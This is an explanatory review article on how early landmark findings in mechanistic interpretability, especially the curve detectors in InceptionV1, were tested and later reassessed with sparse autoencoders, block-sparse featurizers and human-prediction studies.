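# Reassessments of Early Landmark Findings in Mechanistic Interpretability

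## What the early findings claimed and how such claims are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain neural networks by working out what their internal parts compute. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method that the trained network follows, so researchers try to infer it from the network's parts.

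Attempts of this kind predate the name "mechanistic interpretability", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1980s and before. Much of the present vocabulary comes from OpenAI, where *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying neural networks roughly as biologists study cells, one neuron and one connection at a time. A few striking results followed over the next three years, first on image classifiers and then on language models. Other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, have since re-examined those results.

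### Neurons, features and circuits

A network passes its input, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and, in many networks, turns a negative total into zero. The result is the neuron's own activation:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

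Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cars in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Neurons earlier in the network respond to windows and to wheels. The weights excite the car neuron when windows appear in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. As a made-up example, if both weights are 1 and the constant is −1, a window or a wheel alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, while the two together give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron fires only when both are present.

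A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a wheel, a window or a car. A circuit is the part of the computation that carries out one behaviour. The wheel, window and car neurons, with the weights between them, form a circuit that detects cars.

A layer's activations give the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature can be any direction in that space, so it need not correspond to a single neuron. For example, the activations of two neurons might both rise when a photograph contains a car, the second slightly more than the first. The car feature would then be a direction such as (0.6, 0.8), and its strength on a photograph would be 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second.

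In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, but one layer later the car feature was spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They called this superposition. The term now means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations.

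### The parts of a transformer

Most of the later landmarks concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The layers then add to that vector one after another. The running total at each position in the text is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every component works by reading from it and adding to it. One layer performs two additions:

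h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. One set of weights determines which positions the head reads from, and a separate set determines what it copies from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and contains the neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that appears in several later cases, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

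After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3, the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". Researchers often measure how well a model does a task by the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

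Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can estimate how much a single head contributed to a logit difference. But the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get identical outputs. The researcher therefore first has to find the directions that are meaningful. The MLP layers were also hard to analyze from the beginning. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied small models without MLP layers, and they called this a major weakness of their work.

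The meanings of basic terms have also changed. Olah and colleagues used "circuit" for something that connected features, while Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built their circuit from whole attention heads, which are coarser units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three definitions of a feature and tentatively chose a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues now count a structure among the activations as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and also affects behaviour related to that concept. A result can therefore fit the 2020 usage but not the 2026 usage, even if the data are unchanged.

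### What each kind of evidence can show

The oldest method is to find out what activates a unit. Researchers collect the inputs that produce its highest activations, draw artificial test images, or use optimisation to generate an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Optimisation gives causal evidence, since everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation. But all of these tests can miss a second, rarer trigger, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged this possibility even for their best-supported case. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) rates a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence. A good label should predict the unit's response to new inputs, including those that almost fit the label. Even a perfect label does not show how later layers use the signal.

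A network's weights show which earlier units feed a neuron and which later units it feeds. Olah and colleagues valued this evidence because experiments can refute claims based on it. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. But such claims are limited in scope, since describing a dozen neurons falls far short of describing a network's behaviour. There are also usually many small weights that researchers cannot interpret around the large ones that they can.

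A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. It is linear if it uses only a weighted sum of them. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained a network to compare two strings of letters, where the right answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so it was irrelevant to the task. A probe still detected the c in the network's internal vectors at a rate well above chance.

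The same result held for English. One network was trained on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so tense could not help it with its task. A probe could still tell past from present with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was 82.4% for a comparable network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 61% for both networks, and again it made no difference whether tense had been useful.

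Finding out which components a network uses requires intervening on it. Ablation does this by removing a component's contribution and measuring how much performance drops. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, so they replaced the output with its average over other sentences (mean ablation). Resample ablation instead inserts the component's output from a different input. A collapse in performance shows that performance depended on the component under those conditions, but a small drop is harder to interpret because other components sometimes compensate, an effect known as self-repair. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which self-repair made up for about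 70% of the loss, so a head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3.

Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which normally yields "Rome", but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) changed the answer by moving a single state, taken from layer 20 at the word "Tower". Everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the form of the sentence, stays fixed, so the method cannot identify the components that process it. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not identify the components that register the topic of political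 leaders.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose a behaviour needs both component A and component B. Copying A's activation from a run on the right prompt into a run on the wrong prompt doesn't produce the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but copying it in the opposite direction breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, the results reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as separate tests, the first of sufficiency and the second of necessity.

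A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three numbers, based on an argument that Makelov and colleagues made in 2024. An internal state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and the output is the second number plus the third, so A gives 1 and B gives 0. The third number accounts for the whole difference in output, since the first varies without affecting the output and the second, which can affect it, is 0 on both inputs. Replacing B's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with A's changes B's state to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The patch succeeds by the usual criterion, even though the third number, which normally produces the difference, is still 0.

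Patching rests on the assumption that the intervention does not activate a dormant pathway. *Position* (2026) calls this assumption pathway exclusivity and urges researchers to disclose such assumptions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several interventions that agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

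Sparse autoencoders came into wide use after most of the landmarks and figure mainly in the re-examinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's equal to zero

Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. The method finds candidate features without anyone guessing them in advance. These may not be the features the network itself uses, since quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. One concept may be split across several entries, or a specialised entry may absorb part of a general one. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point to tests in which dictionaries from networks with random weights scored about as well on common measures of interpretability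 as dictionaries from trained networks. Such measures therefore cannot by themselves show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

### The landmark findings

Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, date a change of ambition to 2022. Before then most researchers examined single features or neurons, and afterwards some went looking for the entire circuit behind a task. The main claims, in order:

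- March 2020: Olah and colleagues claimed that neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, that the weights between them form a readable curve-detecting algorithm, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.
- March 2022: Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that attention heads which continue repeated patterns (after A B … A, predict B) might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the text before them grows longer.
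- September 2022: Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed superposition in small artificial networks and suggested that it also occurs in real ones.
- October 2022: Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, reported that a transformer trained only to continue games of Othello with legal moves had formed an internal representation of the board, and that changing this representation changed the moves.
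- November 2022: Wang and colleagues presented 26 attention heads that do most of the work when GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- January 2023: Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, said that they had fully reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 (after 112 the count returns to 0) by turning them into rotations around a circle.

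These claims vary considerably in confidence. Nanda and colleagues said they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm their network learned. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and mostly correlational for large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what their artificial networks implied for real ones. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest test they set for it.

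### Four outcomes of a reassessment

Later work can reveal four kinds of problem with a finding. The claim that the car neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels and windows can illustrate two of them. The claim would be wrong if the neuron responded to shiny metal and did not respond to a matt-painted car. It would be incomplete if wheels and windows mattered as described but the neuron still fired at half strength without them. Barez and colleagues consider incompleteness common in the field because an experiment can establish one causal pathway without finding the others.

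A claim is too broad if it holds for the inputs or the network of the original study but fails elsewhere, for example on drawings of cars or in a second network where the authors had said the result would also hold. The last possibility is that every measurement is correct but another description fits better. For example, a direction spread over five neurons might predict the network's "car" answers more accurately than the single neuron does.

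The verdict on a finding depends partly on its original wording. The discovery of a second mechanism would contradict a paper that claimed to explain a behavior "fully", but would only fill a gap in one that had listed what it left unexplained. The following chapters sort each landmark's claims separately into these four outcomes, because claims in the same paper can have different outcomes. Olah and colleagues expected this of their own essay. They presented its three main claims as deliberately speculative and compared them to the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which biologists kept and one of which they abandoned.

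## Curve detectors in InceptionV1, 2020 to 2021

The earliest landmark finding concerned ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues presented them in March 2020 as their leading example of a feature. The same OpenAI team then spent months checking whether the neurons really detect curves, and published a detailed article in 2020 on what makes them fire. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), a second detailed article from the team, examined how earlier layers produce the neurons.

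### Why the team chose curves

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons track properties that a person could name. The slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) list five papers from 2013 to 2017 that reported such neurons or combinations of neurons, and four from 2017 to 2019 that cast doubt on such findings. Some sceptics thought that vision networks rely mainly on texture, or on patterns too faint for people to notice. Others thought that interpretable neurons exist but matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had mislabelled them. For example, a neuron labelled a dog-head detector might instead respond to snouts, or to a kind of fur that only grows on heads.

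Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears, cars or faces. Curve detection was an intermediate case. A computer can draw a curve at any angle and size, which is much harder to do for a dog's head. The curve neurons are also close enough to the pixels that a researcher can, with patience, trace every connection back to the input. Finding curve detectors would be a nontrivial result, because InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs.

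### Four claims about ten neurons

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each neuron therefore produces a whole grid of activations, one for each position. The ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to one orientation. Orientation here runs through a full 360 degrees, since an arc that bulges upwards differs from one that bulges downwards. (A straight line looks the same after half a turn.)

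The team thought that people who argued about whether a neuron "detects curves" often had different claims in mind, and it separated four:

- Causality: curves themselves make the neuron fire, not something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: the neuron fires for many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no other meaningful function. Weak responses to edges and angles are by-products of the way it detects curves.
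- Family: the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

Some of the tests took a lot of manual work, so the team ran those on a single neuron, number 379.

### Evidence from optimised images and photographs

Feature visualization, which optimises images to activate a neuron, produced curves every time the team applied it to the curve neurons, even when they changed the procedure to reward variety. The images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team called combing. They offered several explanations for it without settling on one.

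Feature visualizations are good evidence for causality, but they show only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a feature visualization to a variable name in a computer program: it suggests what the neuron does and provides some causal evidence, but it is not conclusive.

The team therefore examined how neuron 379 responded to ImageNet, the photographs used to train InceptionV1. The neuron fired in just 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU was about −200, and when it did fire, higher activations were exponentially rarer. Random samples from each activation level showed a gradual change. The strongest activations came from curves that matched the feature visualization, and the weak ones from curves that were too flat, tilted or otherwise flawed. Pre-ReLU values near zero came mostly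 from straight lines, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check this, the team calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to the total:

contribution = weight × activation of the earlier neuron

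It then generated pictures of the contributing features, which showed that the curves in the photographs were responsible. The calculation is approximate because, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, their way of multiplying the weights together does not account for a narrow intermediate step between the two layers that turns negative values into zero.

As a check that did not rely on the network, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, a fixed number from each band of activation, without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and images with no curve. His labels matched the activations well, and images that made the neuron fire strongly almost always contained a curve. But many images he had labelled as having no curve also made it fire.

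The team looked at the contributions for those images, found faint curves in many of them, and suggested that the neuron had outperformed the human labeller. This is weak support, because the contributions come largely from line and curve neurons in the previous layer, so a picture of them will tend to look like a curve whether or not the photograph contains one. The labels had problems too, since they all came from one author, who after hundreds of curves had trouble telling faint ones from after-images in his own eyes.

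The labels also showed how hard purity is to measure. Strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on an ordinary frequency plot. Most of the images that counted as curves fell in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, simply because that range contains so many more images. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors and decided not to report how many curves the neuron caught or missed. Instead it weighted each activation level by its size:

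share of the neuron's output = activation × how often it occurs

The measure multiplies each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 10 that occurred 100 times, for example, would count as much as an activation of 500 that occurred twice. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. That may be right, but the purity claim then depends on how nearly half of the neuron's output is interpreted.

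### Synthetic curves and tuning curves

Photographs are not labeled with each curve's angle and radius, so the team drew its own curves, as neuroscientists do when they test cells in the visual system. For neuron 379, the team varied orientation and curvature together and plotted the response as a heat map. The most activating drawings resembled the neuron's feature visualization and raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neuron responded to a wider range of orientations for tighter curves, as geometry would suggest, because a tight arc contains pieces at many orientations and a full circle contains them all.

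Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference to the neuron's response, which supports the view that it detects curves in general. But it also tolerated different radii, which suggested that it might respond to any shape with the right slope. A straight edge is in effect a curve with an infinite radius, and the neuron responded weakly to edges within a narrow band of angles. The team tested this possibility with pairs of straight lines that meet at a corner. The neuron responded when either line ran along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. When the team rounded the corner in stages, the peak response rose at every stage. The neuron therefore responds to both corners and curves, but more strongly to curves.

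The heat map also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the neurons fragile and reported the same weakness in other neuron families, as early as the network's second layer. The label "curve detector" therefore describes how the neuron generally responds but does not predict its exact activation on a given drawing.

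A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. The method is standard in neuroscience, and Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using it. The team rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron and recorded the responses of all ten curve neurons. Each neuron's response formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next began. This pattern is hard to explain if the neurons detect ten different things that happen to involve curves. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites the curve work when it compares mechanistic interpretability with neuroscience.

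For the synthetic curves, Cammarata introduced the radial tuning curve, which plots a neuron's activation around a circle. The angle gives the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance from the centre gives the activation. A neuron with one preferred orientation appears as a single petal, and one that also responds to the opposite orientation has a second petal across the circle.

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, and their responses to orientation differ between layers. In the two layers before mixed3b, the neurons respond strongly to one orientation and weakly to the opposite one. These weak responses, which the team called echoes, are gone in mixed3b. Other families, such as line detectors, cannot distinguish opposite orientations, so their responses repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. In the layer after mixed3b, it is harder to tell which neurons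 are curve detectors. One apparent curve detector there, which also responded at two other angles, turned out to detect the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team treated the boundary between a curve and an object as a judgement call.

The radial plot for mixed3b also counts against the family claim as the team worded it. It has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so the ten neurons do not cover every orientation equally well. The team pointed out that other neurons in the network, which it called double curve detectors, respond to two orientations each and help to fill the gaps. But then the full coverage belongs to a larger group than the ten. (Later work found the missing orientations in combinations of neurons, as in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), or redescribed the whole family as one continuous representation, as in *Structuring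 Sparsity* (2026).)

### How earlier layers produce a curve detector

All of this evidence concerns what the neurons respond to. *Curve Circuits* tried to explain why, starting from the weights. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the procedure. The researchers took a neuron, displayed its weights from earlier layers beside pictures of what the earlier neurons detect, and sorted those neurons into families. They repeated this back to the input. The resulting account has five layers:

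1. Gabor filters respond to short edges at particular angles. Each one depends on which side of the edge is dark.
2. The next layer combines filters with their light-dark opposites, so its neurons respond to an edge whichever side is dark.
3. The third layer joins edges into lines and very small curves.
4. The fourth contains larger early curve detectors, the ones with echoes.
5. In mixed3b, lines and early curves combine into the ten curve detectors.

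In the final step, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve neuron to each of the ten curve detectors, with one weight for each relative position. If the two neurons have similar orientations, the grid contains an arc of positive weights in the shape of the curve, so a short piece of curve at the right tilt anywhere along that arc adds to the detector's input. If the two neurons have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

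In a made-up example, the arc crosses five cells, each with a weight of +1 from the matching early neuron and −1 from the opposite one. A curve that fits the arc activates the matching neuron in all five cells, for a total of 5. A curve that lines up in only two cells gives 2, and one that activates the opposite neuron in all five gives −5, which becomes zero. This also suggests how the echoes disappear, since an early neuron's weak response to the wrong orientation meets strong inhibition from the neuron that prefers that orientation.

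The weights for the other curve detectors follow the same pattern, turned to a different angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed this with four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. The mathematical term for the symmetry is equivariance:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of neuron activations, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image has the same effect as moving the activations around the list. With ten evenly spaced detectors, turning the image by 36 degrees would pass each neuron's activation to its neighbour. Someone who understands one detector therefore understands all ten, and across the whole circuit the symmetry reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

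In the real network, the equation holds only approximately because the spacing is uneven and some rotated copies are missing. The authors say they picked the four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so their diagram shows the pattern at its clearest. In one further test, they trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network classified images very badly but still formed curve detectors in the corresponding layer.

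### The hand-built neurons

The most unusual evidence came from rebuilding the circuit. Olah wrote a short Python program that set the weights of an empty network according to the account above, without training it or copying anything from InceptionV1. The network had about 50,000 weights, and his slides describe it as hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata then extended the work for *Curve Circuits*.

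The researchers showed the same synthetic curves to both networks. Cammarata and colleagues report that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had written in 2020 that they "significantly mimic" the originals. The artificial neurons reproduced the response to shape but could not handle varied colours and textures, so they lacked much of the tolerance that the generality claim describes.

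Rabiza concludes that the team had correctly identified how this part of InceptionV1 is organised. The experiment alone cannot support that conclusion, because two networks can respond alike to a set of drawings but compute their responses differently. It does show that the account is complete enough for a person to build a working curve detector for simple drawings by following it. The case that InceptionV1 works the same way depends on its weights, which contain the arcs and the inhibition that the account describes. The weights also contain many small connections whose role the team did not understand, and the hand-built network does not show what they do.

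A stricter test would replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the artificial neurons and measure how well the network still classifies photographs. Agreement on synthetic curves cannot predict the result, because photographs are full of colour and texture, which the artificial neurons handle worst. Later layers may also depend on details of the natural activations that do not appear in responses to synthetic curves.

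### What the evidence established in 2021

Causality was the best supported of the four claims. Optimised images, photographs, drawings and weights all indicated that the neurons detect curves, and because these methods have different weaknesses, a single error is very unlikely to have produced the agreement. Generality held across the drawings the team tried, apart from the fragility. Purity was less well supported, since the tests could rule out a second kind of stimulus only if it was both common and strongly activating. The family claim depended partly on neurons outside the family.

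There was also evidence that the rest of the network uses the curve detectors. In the next layer, weights from curves facing inwards around a centre produce circle detectors, and weights from curves facing outwards produce what the team called evolute detectors. The same arrangement occurs at smaller scales in earlier layers. This shows that neighbouring neurons use the curve detectors, but not that the detectors affect the network's final answer. The team did show such an effect for a different circuit. Olah reports that InceptionV1 misclassified right-facing animals after the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks.

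The curve detector work was strong evidence that some neurons beyond the simplest edge detectors have a readable meaning, but much weaker evidence about neurons in general. The team had picked curves partly because they were easy to study, and work it expected to take a week took months. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers, and he listed fully understanding a single network as an open challenge.

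## Curve detectors examined again, 2021 to 2026

At some orientations, none of the ten curve neurons in mixed3b responds strongly. If InceptionV1 stores features in superposition, the detectors for those orientations could be directions spread over several neurons, which would be missed by examining one neuron at a time. Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for them in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

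### Curve features that no single neuron shows

Gorton trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of InceptionV1's five early vision layers, ending with mixed3b. The training data were activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and barely activate the network, so she sampled strong activations more often. For mixed3b, the SAE's dictionary had eight times as many entries as the layer had neurons.

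She then repeated the 2020 synthetic-curve test on the dictionary's features, varying orientation and radius. Some features behaved almost exactly like the known curve neurons. Others preferred orientations in the gaps left by those neurons and appear as new petals on the radial plot. The original claim that the ten neurons together cover every orientation was therefore wrong, though it is closer to true of the whole layer, which has more curve features than the team had listed.

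The dictionaries also split some neurons that had been hard to label:

- Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both.
- Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. It split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.
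- Neuron 44 in the network's second layer, which the OpenAI team could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns.

Gorton suspected that the leftover double-curve feature was an autoencoder error, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's peak activation fell and the peak activations of the two single-curve features rose. This is consistent with two features sharing one neuron. But she changed only the autoencoder, not the network, so the penalty itself may partly explain the trend.

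Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count. Mixed3b consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computing power, she had trained only on the 5 × 5 branch, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. But when she later trained on the whole layer, many features appeared to be spread across branches, and even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so this problem affects the result about them less than most. None of her tests altered a feature and measured the effect on later layers, so they show that the layer represents these curves but not that the network uses the new features.

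### One loop in place of many detectors

Filling the gaps with more detectors raises the question of how many there are, since a larger dictionary could divide the circle of orientations into ever narrower ranges. *Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026 by Thomas Fel and colleagues, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this question, arguing that InceptionV1 has one continuous representation of a curve's orientation and that both the neurons and the SAE features are fragments of it.

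Ordinary SAE training encourages fragments because it penalises active dictionary entries. Specifying a point on a circle takes at least two numbers, so an exact description would need at least two active entries for every curve. The penalty is lower if many entries each represent one stretch of the circle, with one active at a time. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls this shattering. In real networks, the company mostly saw a milder form, dilution, in which neighbouring points share some of their entries.

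Fel and colleagues changed what the penalty counts. Their block-sparse featurizer groups the dictionary's directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks:

h ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, with most of the z's equal to zero

Each D is a set of directions, and each z is a short list of positive or negative coordinates along them. Once a block is active, it can use all its coordinates without further penalty. For InceptionV1, each block could have 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. A single block stayed active for synthetic curves at every orientation.

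They then rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution, which traces a closed loop. Any such loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, where the first completes one cycle per full rotation of the curve, the second two and the third three. These three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance.

A simplified version shows how this encodes an angle. Give each harmonic two coordinates, the cosine and sine of θ, 2θ or 3θ, and scale them to match the variance shares (√59 ≈ 7.7, √18 ≈ 4.2, √12 ≈ 3.5):

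| Orientation θ | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (7.7, 0) | (4.2, 0) | (3.5, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 7.7) | (−4.2, 0) | (0, −3.5) |
| 180° | (−7.7, 0) | (4.2, 0) | (−3.5, 0) |

The first pair is enough to identify a curve's orientation. The second pair repeats every 180°, so it cannot distinguish a curve from one facing the opposite way, and the third repeats every 120°.

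The block's effect on each neuron is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and different weights give different kinds of neuron. The function cos θ is a broad bump that reaches zero 90° from its peak. The sum cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ peaks at 3 and reaches zero after 45°, which is closer to the narrow petal of a curve detector. A neuron that follows cos 2θ alone responds equally to orientations 180° apart. The sum cos θ + 2 cos 2θ equals 3 at 0° and 1 at 180°, which resembles the echoes in the layers before mixed3b.

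Fel and colleagues credit the 2020 work with observing that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180° instead of every 360°, and they use the second harmonic to explain this. The 2020 article on equivariance does not quite report this observation. Olah and colleagues listed curve detectors separately from the families that repeat every 180°, such as line detectors, and explained the 180° repetition more simply, by the symmetry of the feature itself. The second harmonic could make a neuron repeat every 180°, but Fel and colleagues did not trace particular neurons to it.

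Harmonics can describe any response on a circle, including noise, so the group tested whether noise or the featurizer had created the higher harmonics. When they gave the block an input that contained only the first harmonic, so did the output. When they added random noise as large as the part they had removed, the second and third harmonics each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for real curves. Neither noise nor the featurizer had therefore created the higher harmonics in the response to real curves. The first harmonic was less dominant in InceptionV1's raw response to the curves (44%, 26% and 17% for the first three harmonics), so the 59/18/12 split describes the block more than the network.

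Ten evenly spaced neurons with narrow, bell-shaped responses would also trace a loop with strong second and third harmonics, because a narrow peak requires them. A ring of separate detectors and a continuous loop can both describe the same activations, and the harmonics do not distinguish between them.

The case for the block therefore rests mostly on economy, since one unit covers every orientation, including those in the gaps. Most of the supporting measurements come from other data and networks. On artificial data built from known shapes, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. On DINOv3, a much newer vision network, blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. A more direct test would be to set the block's coordinates to an angle inside one of the gaps and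 check whether the next layer of InceptionV1 responds as it does to a real curve at that angle. The group did steer blocks in this way, but in an image generator.

### How much an optimised image explains

The original case for curve detectors also relied on the optimised images that feature visualization produces. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) treated these images as evidence that curves make the neurons fire and that the neurons do not also detect something else. Two groups of experiments have since tested how reliable such images are as evidence.

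In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what activates a unit in InceptionV1. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced very low activation, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With optimised images as the examples, ten participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more than optimised images, and experts did no better than lay participants.

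This version of the task was easy because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. Photographs may also have had an advantage as examples because the test images were photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are meant to predict behaviour on natural images.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested a remaining argument for optimised images, that they isolate what causes a unit to activate. A photograph of a dog contains both eyes and a face, while an optimised image might contain only the part that matters. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. They covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated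 the unit more.

| What participants saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, or other alternatives | 66–67% |
| Nothing | 60% |

The study recruited 323 online workers. The two lead authors, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible was correct 63% of the time.

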